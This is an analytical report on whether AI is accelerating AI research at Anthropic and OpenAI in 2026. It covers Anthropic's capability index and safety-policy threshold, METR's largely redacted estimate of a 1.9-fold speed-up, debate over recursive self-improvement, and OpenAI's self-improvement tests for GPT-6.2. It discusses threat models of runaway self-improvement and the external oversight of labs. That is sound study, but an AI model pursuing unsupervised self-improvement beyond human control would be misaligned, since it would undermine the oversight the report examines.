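From April the speed of progress was the main issue. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores on its capability index, the AECI, and let the slope change at a chosen model. Progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) when the change was set at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of more than four) when it was set one model later, at Opus 4.6. The larger increase depends heavily on one jump between two models released two months apart, so it is a poor guide to a lasting trend. Opus 4.7, which followed within days of Mythos Preview, scored in line with the earlier, slower trend.

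Anthropic didn't dispute that the slope had changed, but it declined to declare the threshold met because it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people behind the advances told the company in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were commercially sensitive. It also argued that a fourfold uplift among staff would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because experiments also need computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger.

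That estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to research work. In a simple model, if researchers produce *u* times as much, the pace of progress is multiplied by

$$a = u^{\varepsilon}$$

where the exponent *ε* is the elasticity, which is below 1 if extra work brings diminishing returns. If it takes a fortyfold uplift to double the pace, *ε* is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the same fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 1.75. That implies an *ε* of about 0.40, and then an uplift of less than six is enough to double the pace. With the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff later reported, the first exponent gives a factor of 1.6 and the second gives 2.7. The real elasticity may well change as uplift grows, but in this simple model the choice of exponent decides whether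 Anthropic is below its threshold or far above it.

Later estimates moved closer to two. In its August risk report, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the estimate was at least 1.5 in September's system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR published its own estimate of 1.9 on 5 November. Four days later, in the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it still did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

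### How 1.5 can be less than 2, and when it might not be

A factor of 1.5 means that Anthropic makes 18 months' worth of progress in a year, which is less than the 24 months the threshold calls for. But "at least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it is also consistent with a true value of 2, which would meet the threshold.

The estimate also depends on the period over which progress is averaged. If progress ran at the old pace for six months and at twice that pace for the next six, the average for the year would be 1.5 times the old pace, even though the current pace had already doubled. A longer period guards against mistaking one good model for a trend, but it makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change.

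The choice of baseline can have an even larger effect. Suppose models gained 10 points a year until 2024 and 15 in 2025, and now gain 24. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast as before 2025 but only 1.6 times as fast as in 2025. Version 3.0 of the policy used a fixed baseline, the years from 2018 to 2024. Under version 3.4, the baseline includes the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025, so 2025 could become the standard that later progress has to double. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach than under the fixed baseline and gives Anthropic a reason to attribute past gains to people.

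### An honest judgement or a moving threshold

METR's review of the August report supports the view that Anthropic made an honest judgement about a close case. METR, which had access to the private data and no stake in the company, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later evidence differently and wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed already.

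The public wording of the August report is harder to defend. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and it thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but few readers would guess a number so close to 2, and the margin of error is surely larger than the 0.03 difference. This doesn't prove selective reporting, because it is unknown whether Anthropic had calculated the same number.

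On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company could have waited for a model that clearly passed, so the declaration is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that it drew the threshold to stay always just out of reach. The card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, does not contradict the filing, because the card assesses one model and the filing concerns the company's expected rate of progress.

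The history of the policy fits a more modest criticism, that Anthropic reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold before it got there. Under the 2023 policy, a model that got ahead of its safeguards would have triggered a pause. By November 2026, crossing the threshold mainly led to further reports, external review and a list of projects that Anthropic had partly completed. The entry-level threshold, which Anthropic would probably have crossed first, no longer existed. In August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision, and it would have been hard to argue that such a model could not do a junior researcher's work. Anthropic announced each of these changes and explained most of them, so this was not concealment. But a reader who knew only that the company had a threshold for automated research would have overestimated what it would do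 on reaching it.

The timing of the declaration is open to question. Version 3.4 counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen, so the company met the threshold as soon as it expected one and thought AI a plausible cause. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned only that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it declared the threshold met. Either its forecasts changed quickly in those two weeks or it was slow to act on them. Anthropic's dated internal forecasts would help settle this, but METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

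## METR's investigation of research speed inside Anthropic

Anthropic's figures show how much of its research Claude does, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. METR investigated that question at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, it published its assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

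### What METR could see

Anthropic invited METR to do the study. Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it has tested models for several developers for years. It earns no money from either result, but it could not do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation.

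The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers, and figures on training efficiency. These figures covered pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. METR also saw how much computing power went into training, how many people worked on research and how much the company spent on running AI agents. Anthropic also shared which employees it credited with which advances, and forecasts for a future model. This range was useful because benchmark scores alone do not show whether progress came from faster research or more chips.

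METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic set the scope beforehand, and it was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share relevant data because it considered them too sensitive. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic for their scores. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had not asked to try them.

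Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR frequently, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR could hardly have understood so much material in eleven weeks without them. But their help also meant that employees of the company under review prepared part of the evidence. Nothing in the published account suggests that they slanted it, though an outside team would struggle to notice a missing relevant record that nobody had mentioned.

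In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. A smaller METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. It drew only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text, though it removed nothing. Anthropic cut far more from the November assessment, which gave METR firmer rights and far more sensitive data.

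### From benchmark scores to a factor of 1.9

METR's main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has one score and one date. Release dates would not work for models that Anthropic never released, so METR could use the day on which most employees got access. It then compared how fast the scores rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rose by 15 points a year in the earlier period and by 28.5 points a year in the later one. The acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one:

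$$\frac{28.5}{15} = 1.9$$

For Anthropic's real scores, METR put the acceleration factor at 1.9, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier pace were 15 points a year, that interval would put the recent pace between 22.5 and 42 points a year. At the central estimate, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The Associated Press report on NewsBreak quotes METR's comparison, in which the past year's progress on benchmarks appears to equal the progress made "between October 2023 and October 2025".

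The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the calculation. It also doesn't cover the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

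Task difficulty matters because the index has to convert percentages into ability. A simple case is a model that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it. If a benchmark has equally many tasks at every level of difficulty, a rise from 50% to 60% takes the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%. But if most tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very hard, the model has to improve more to get from 80% to 90%, because those tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. If difficulty follows a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, the model has to improve exactly twice as much. Recent models score near the top of many benchmarks, so whether their results look like steady progress or acceleration can depend on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed.

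When METR included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's, the estimated factor fell to 1.4, which is below the bottom of the 95% interval. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR does not settle on either explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists this result among the study's important limitations but still considers the central finding significant. That seems fair, since every variant of the estimate was above 1, but the variants range from a barely noticeable change to a large one.

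METR gave a looser range for its overall conclusion, saying it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The range is a judgement based on benchmarks, interviews and internal data, much of it now redacted, although thezvi labels the range a confidence interval. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

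METR's investigators do not seem to have expected this answer. METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. thezvi adds that the team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. People who change their minds after seeing private data are more credible than people who find what they predicted, but this is only indirect support for a number that others cannot reproduce.

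### What the unreleased models added

The system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either. The newer models matter more than this difference because they help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

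Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, but one unusually good model adds 10 points at once. Scores then rise by 25 points that year, which gives an acceleration factor of about 1.7 even though the underlying pace has not changed. Over the next six months, scores should rise by about 7.5 points if this was a single jump, or by about 14 if the pace has really risen to 28.5 points a year.

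thezvi grants that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models weaken that argument, and Brinsa reports that they made a lasting change look more plausible to METR. But outsiders cannot test the models that make the difference. Until Anthropic releases them or lets someone else measure them, the best evidence for a lasting change rests on scores from Anthropic's own records.

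### Reasons the factor could be too high or too low

The benchmarks in the index consist mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Choosing a promising research question, or deciding to abandon one after a month, is much harder to score. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks with clear answers, because an automatic grader can supply the reward. A company's models could therefore improve faster on what the index measures than on other work. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less certain about how the acceleration affects broader, vaguer ones.

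The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, a recent pace of 28.5 would be only a 1.4-fold acceleration. METR says it could be overestimating the acceleration because of a slow baseline, the focus on checkable tasks, or causes of progress other than AI.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, Anthropic is still automating more of its research, and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' practical effects. METR had considered the reasons for a lower figure, as well as private evidence, and still thought 2 more likely than 1.4.

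### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A faster pace is evidence of AI improving AI only if nothing else explains it. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in the computing power used for training, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. This is one of the assessment's firmest findings, although it does not rule out other causes such as hiring, better management or more chips for experiments.

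Brinsa reports that Anthropic's researchers and other staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's best guess, with substantial uncertainty, is that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later.

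The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research, and it does not mean that research would stop without AI. If research now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, the acceleration is the extra 0.9. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of this and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that by about 1.6. The 1.6 is rough because the inputs are rough, but it is a better estimate than 1.9 of what AI itself contributed.

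Outsiders cannot examine how METR reached 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. They can follow the method behind the benchmark estimate, even if they lack some of the scores. The estimate of the share due to AI may be right, but it is much weaker evidence, because it is a small team's subjective judgement and people inside the company disagree.

The interviews' account of how AI speeds up research is easier to believe. One researcher told METR that people had sometimes skipped experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they tried far more ideas. METR also heard that AI helps mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although it saw some signs that these would soon matter more. McCandlish read the findings the same way, writing in the statement that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training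 on its own". Because humans direct the research, the acceleration is not recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense, however large it is.

Staff gave much higher numbers for their own work. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae, two of METR's reasons were that people answered with little effort and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

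### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version lacks most of the evidence that METR thought mattered most, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and much of its support, other than benchmark scores, for an acceleration. According to KSL, Anthropic's redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

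METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Informed people disagree about what the records mean, so other experts might have read them differently. Readers therefore lose more from the redactions than they would if every record supported the same conclusion.

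McCandlish admitted in the statement that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the company did so because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision, although it was still weighing the arguments.

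The second reason is serious. If a particular training method or way of using agents had doubled the pace of research, a competitor could copy it, and everybody would have less time to prepare for more capable models. But this justifies redacting methods much more than it justifies redacting conclusions. A competitor learns little from a more precise acceleration factor, or from how confident METR was that AI caused the acceleration. Some finer estimates might reveal which part of training had improved most, so a few redactions of that kind could be justified. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell which methods and conclusions Anthropic removed. The company also had a commercial interest in secrecy, which would lead it to remove much of the same material.

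Brinsa thinks the acceleration itself matters less than how little outsiders get to see, and how late. He argues that if models help to build their successors, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. thezvi is more forgiving. He praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if the report could not have appeared without them, but he wants Congress to see the full text and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Confidential review by a second group would address much of the worry about competitors and provide an independent check on METR's judgement.

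The redactions withhold most of the key evidence, but they do so fairly openly. Readers know that the evidence is missing, the reason Anthropic gave, and that an outside organisation saw the original. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusion, even though that conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

### What the private August report adds

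The stronger criticism concerns the risk report Anthropic published in August, in which the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

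The wording of the private report shows that Anthropic knew how close the figure was to two, which METR's own calculation of 1.97 from that report could not show by itself. METR suggested, as Brinsa also reports, that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This fits the description of selective reporting. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the company's own doubt about the number its policy depended on. Anthropic did give METR the private version, which is how the difference came to light, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. The omission therefore misled readers more about the speed of research than about the danger of the models already in use. But the threshold concerned speed, and Anthropic could have admitted that it might already have doubled its pace without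 revealing a trade secret.

### Whether the threshold had been crossed

The day after METR's assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. She had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She based her argument on METR's finding that progress was running about twice as fast as before, and on its view that AI was the main reason. She called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

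On a strict reading, the central estimates fall slightly short of a doubling. The estimated factor is 1.9, and if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic was moving at about 1.6 times the pace it could expect without AI. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, so an unusually slow baseline would weaken her case. In her favour, 2 is well inside METR's interval, and the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen. A company that had measured 1.9 and had further automation on the way would have needed a good reason to expect less than 2.

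Four days later, Anthropic also declared the threshold met, based on its overall pace and its expectations for future models. That supports Cotra on the policy question but does not show that progress had already doubled by October. McCandlish's promised analysis was also to cover the company's position on the threshold and set out new safety and security measures.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

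Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra explains why in three steps, the first of which separates computing power from better methods. Anthropic's own example, in which a doubled pace turns a ninefold gain into an 81-fold one, can illustrate this step. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times under reasonable assumptions, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

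The second step is that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that the speed of algorithmic progress, *s*, depends on research labour *L* and experimental computing power *C*, both measured relative to their old levels, according to

$$s = L^{\lambda} C^{1-\lambda}$$

The exponent *λ* describes how much labour matters. If labour and computing power matter equally, *λ* is 0.5. With *C* unchanged, labour must then rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so getting new methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

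Finally, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Hiring and growing computing power used to compensate for this. At the faster pace, the easy ideas run out sooner while the human workforce grows about as slowly as before, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that the required uplift is now about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside the company. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls.

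The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the polls are weak evidence and the calculation depends heavily on *λ*. If labour matters less, with *λ* at 0.3, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes about 39 times as much labour, even before ideas get harder to find. That is close to the fortyfold uplift that Anthropic thought it would need when it released Mythos Preview in April. The staff's answers therefore explain a doubled pace at the higher value of *λ*, but fall far short of it at 0.3. The steps of her argument are sound, and they show why a twelvefold uplift should not be treated as twelvefold progress, but they cannot confirm METR's estimate.

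### Whether a doubled pace sustains itself

The most alarming reading of METR's finding is that the acceleration will now compound. Cotra subtitled her essay "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", and thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. Both caution that the future may turn out differently.

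Whether the loop sustains itself depends on a race between better tools and harder problems. Suppose that progress comes in equal steps. Each step makes the next one harder by a factor *d*, but also makes researchers more productive by a factor *u*. If the current step takes time *t*, the next one takes

$$t \times \frac{d}{u}$$

Suppose the current step takes ten months and each later step requires 50% more work than the one before, so *d* is 1.5. If the better AI from each step makes researchers 80% more productive, *u* is 1.8, and the next two steps take about 8.3 and 6.9 months. However many steps followed, they would all fit within 60 months. This is the runaway Good had in mind, although in reality something the model leaves out would stop it. If better AI makes researchers only 30% more productive, the steps take 10, 11.5 and 13.3 months, and progress slows down even though AI helps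 more each time.

A company could have just doubled its pace in either case. Moving its entire research staff to a much better coding model, for example, might make everyone faster within a few months. That gain would be large, but the company could make the same switch only once. To keep accelerating, it would need later models to bring further gains big enough to more than offset the growing difficulty. METR's benchmark calculation cannot show whether they do, because it only compares the old pace with the new one and does not measure whether the new pace is still rising.

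METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. It therefore thinks there is a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if METR is right, the lack of a bottleneck would only make continued acceleration possible, without showing that productivity will grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

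Before METR's report, Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model above, he expects *u* to stay well below *d*. METR's finding should make people somewhat less sure of that, because an acceleration of 1.9, mostly due to AI, suggests that AI already has a large effect on research in at least one company. It doesn't refute him, because his argument is about how quickly that effect grows as models improve. DeepMind's index showed a smaller acceleration, about 1.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two companies use different measures, and Anthropic may really be ahead, but its doubled pace is not yet evidence of a general trend.

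Some forecasters extend the trend in automation instead of the trend in scores. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's published data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But companies tend to start by handing over the tasks that AI does best, and the remaining ones may take much longer. Anthropic's scale also has a level above "leads", so even if the mid-2027 forecast came true and Claude led every task, people would still write the high-level prompts and supervise the results.

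## OpenAI's research intern and its "High" rating for self-improvement

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model on public sale that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety policy. OpenAI based the announcement on records of how its researchers use agents, and the rating largely on tests of the model.

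### What counts as an intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of building an AI research intern. He predicted one by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI declared the first goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined an intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

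The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks would meet it, as would one that finished nine in ten. OpenAI chose the goal, worded the definition and judged the result, and its evidence is a set of indicators with no pass mark. This makes the claim hard to refute. The claim is also modest, since human interns need supervision too.

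The system planned for March 2028 would do research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision, so it would fall short of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's statement, in a separate post, that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". The company also did not present its progress as purely good news. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at about the same time asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

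### What the usage records show

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, median use had risen to more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and use at the 90th percentile was over $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

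The most quoted figure compares the agents' running time with people's working time. Until June, agents ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. With an eight-hour workday, that is 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends the night on a failed approach presumably adds as much to the total as one that spends it solving the problem.

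The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the period. The added computing power could explain part, perhaps most, of the increase.

OpenAI then sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI R&D into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, including code, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. This makes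 planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment can run to thousands of lines. Even so, the pattern fits OpenAI's account that people choose the direction of the research.

Some of the most persuasive evidence is less formal. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for getting technical support from other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that picked up the questions. They presumably found help elsewhere. This is better evidence than a survey in which people guess how much AI helps them, but it concerns repairs to research infrastructure, which is only one bottleneck.

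OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as quickly as these measures. It gave no acceleration factor to compare with METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

### Naam's reading of the task data

OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the groups. But over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate without help was less than half the overall rate for that group. Those tasks would also take a person at most one working day, whereas the definition of the intern extends to tasks of a few days.

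Ramez Naam, the futurist who doubts that AI's self-improvement can yet sustain itself, interpreted OpenAI's chart more harshly. In his view, agents reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length did not change from January to July 2026. If he is right, researchers had to check almost everything their agents did.

OpenAI's statement that success rates rose comes closest to a reply, and both readings can be correct. Suppose agents succeeded in January at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 4-to-8-hour tasks, and in July at 80%, 70% and 50%. They would have become much better at longer tasks, yet the longest task they finished 80% of the time would still take 15 minutes. At a 50% threshold, the same invented data would show agents advancing from tasks that take an hour or two to tasks that take most of a day.

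The success rate an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. A rate of 50% is useful when an agent tries to speed up a program, because the researcher can run the program, see at once whether it got faster and try again. The same rate would be intolerable for changes to a training run that costs millions of dollars and in which faults appear weeks later.

The mix of tasks also complicates Naam's reading. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. If they also delegated harder 15-minute jobs as they came to trust the agents, the success rate could stay flat while the agents improved. The rate could also overstate improvement, because researchers learn which jobs not to give agents. The data also end before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Naam's point therefore weakens any claim that agents became much more dependable in the first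 half of 2026, but it does not refute OpenAI's claim to have an intern, because OpenAI never said how dependable an intern has to be.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High for self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

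A model is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which the framework equates with fully automated AI R&D. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also qualifies if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model with security controls that meet the framework's High standard. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is close to the pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy, though OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough.

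A fivefold pace is also far beyond the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. In the simple model in which a company's pace grows as a power of its researchers' output, an exponent of 0.40 means that an uplift of just under six doubles the pace. To quintuple it would take an uplift of

$$5^{1/0.40} \approx 56$$

OpenAI could therefore go well past the point where Anthropic declared its own threshold met without meeting the speed criterion for Critical. High is a much lower threshold, based on the help researchers get rather than how fast models improve.

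The High definition is hard to apply because it relies on a comparison with an imaginary engineer, whose work nobody can observe. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. If an agent achieved a third as much in a day as a good engineer, each researcher already had the equivalent of one extra engineer, but if it achieved a tenth as much, each had less than a third of one. The usage records are not enough to tell which is true, because they measure hours rather than results. OpenAI's definition of an intern also describes a less capable helper than a mid-career engineer, so the company could announce the intern in September and wait until November for the High rating without contradicting itself.

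### The five tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses two models, the larger Astra and the cheaper Sol. It rates both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra High for self-improvement. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests. Two belong to an initial stage and three to a secondary stage, so OpenAI presumably uses the first two as a screen.

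In the first test, Internal Research Debugging, the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and must identify the cause. This is close to what researchers do every day, and to the troubleshooting that OpenAI's staff already leave to agents. But someone must know the cause to grade the answer, so the test covers only problems that people have already solved and cannot show whether the model would find a fault that everyone has missed.

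In the other initial test, KernelGen 1P, the model has to write a kernel, a small program that carries out calculations on a chip. The kernel must run faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and produce the same output. A company can use such a gain immediately, because a training run may repeat the calculation billions of times. The gain for the whole run depends on what share of the run's time the kernel took. If it took 10% and the model makes it twice as fast, the run speeds up by only about 5%.

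In NanoGPT, the first of the secondary tests, the model tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of prediction accuracy. Astra cut the baseline time by 42.87% (a 1.75x speedup) and Sol by 14.59% (1.17x). thezvi calls the result a huge jump and a sign of how quickly models go from slightly to very helpful once they are good enough at a task.

How impressive the cut is depends on the baseline. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar public contest, participants reduced the training time from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes within two years. A few well-known tricks would be enough to cut the first version's time by 43%, but the same percentage cut to the latest version would be very hard to achieve.

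Frontier research works partly this way. Researchers try ideas on small models because they can afford hundreds of attempts, then use the ones that seem likely to work at a larger scale. If Astra's changes carried over fully to a large model, OpenAI would get as much from its chips as if it had bought 75% more of them. They probably would not carry over fully, because some tricks help only small models, and the largest runs have problems that small ones don't, such as chip failures and the need to exchange data among thousands of chips. The test also supplies the goal and an exact score, whereas a frontier researcher has to decide which small experiments are worth running and which results to trust in a run that the company can afford only once.

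In PostTrainBench Lite, the model being tested receives an already trained language model and has to improve that model's performance on a given task within fixed limits on time and computing power. Of the five tests, this is the closest to one AI system training another. It is also similar to the experiments in which Anthropic's agents reduced known failures in small models. The main limitation of both is that people choose the task and the measure of success.

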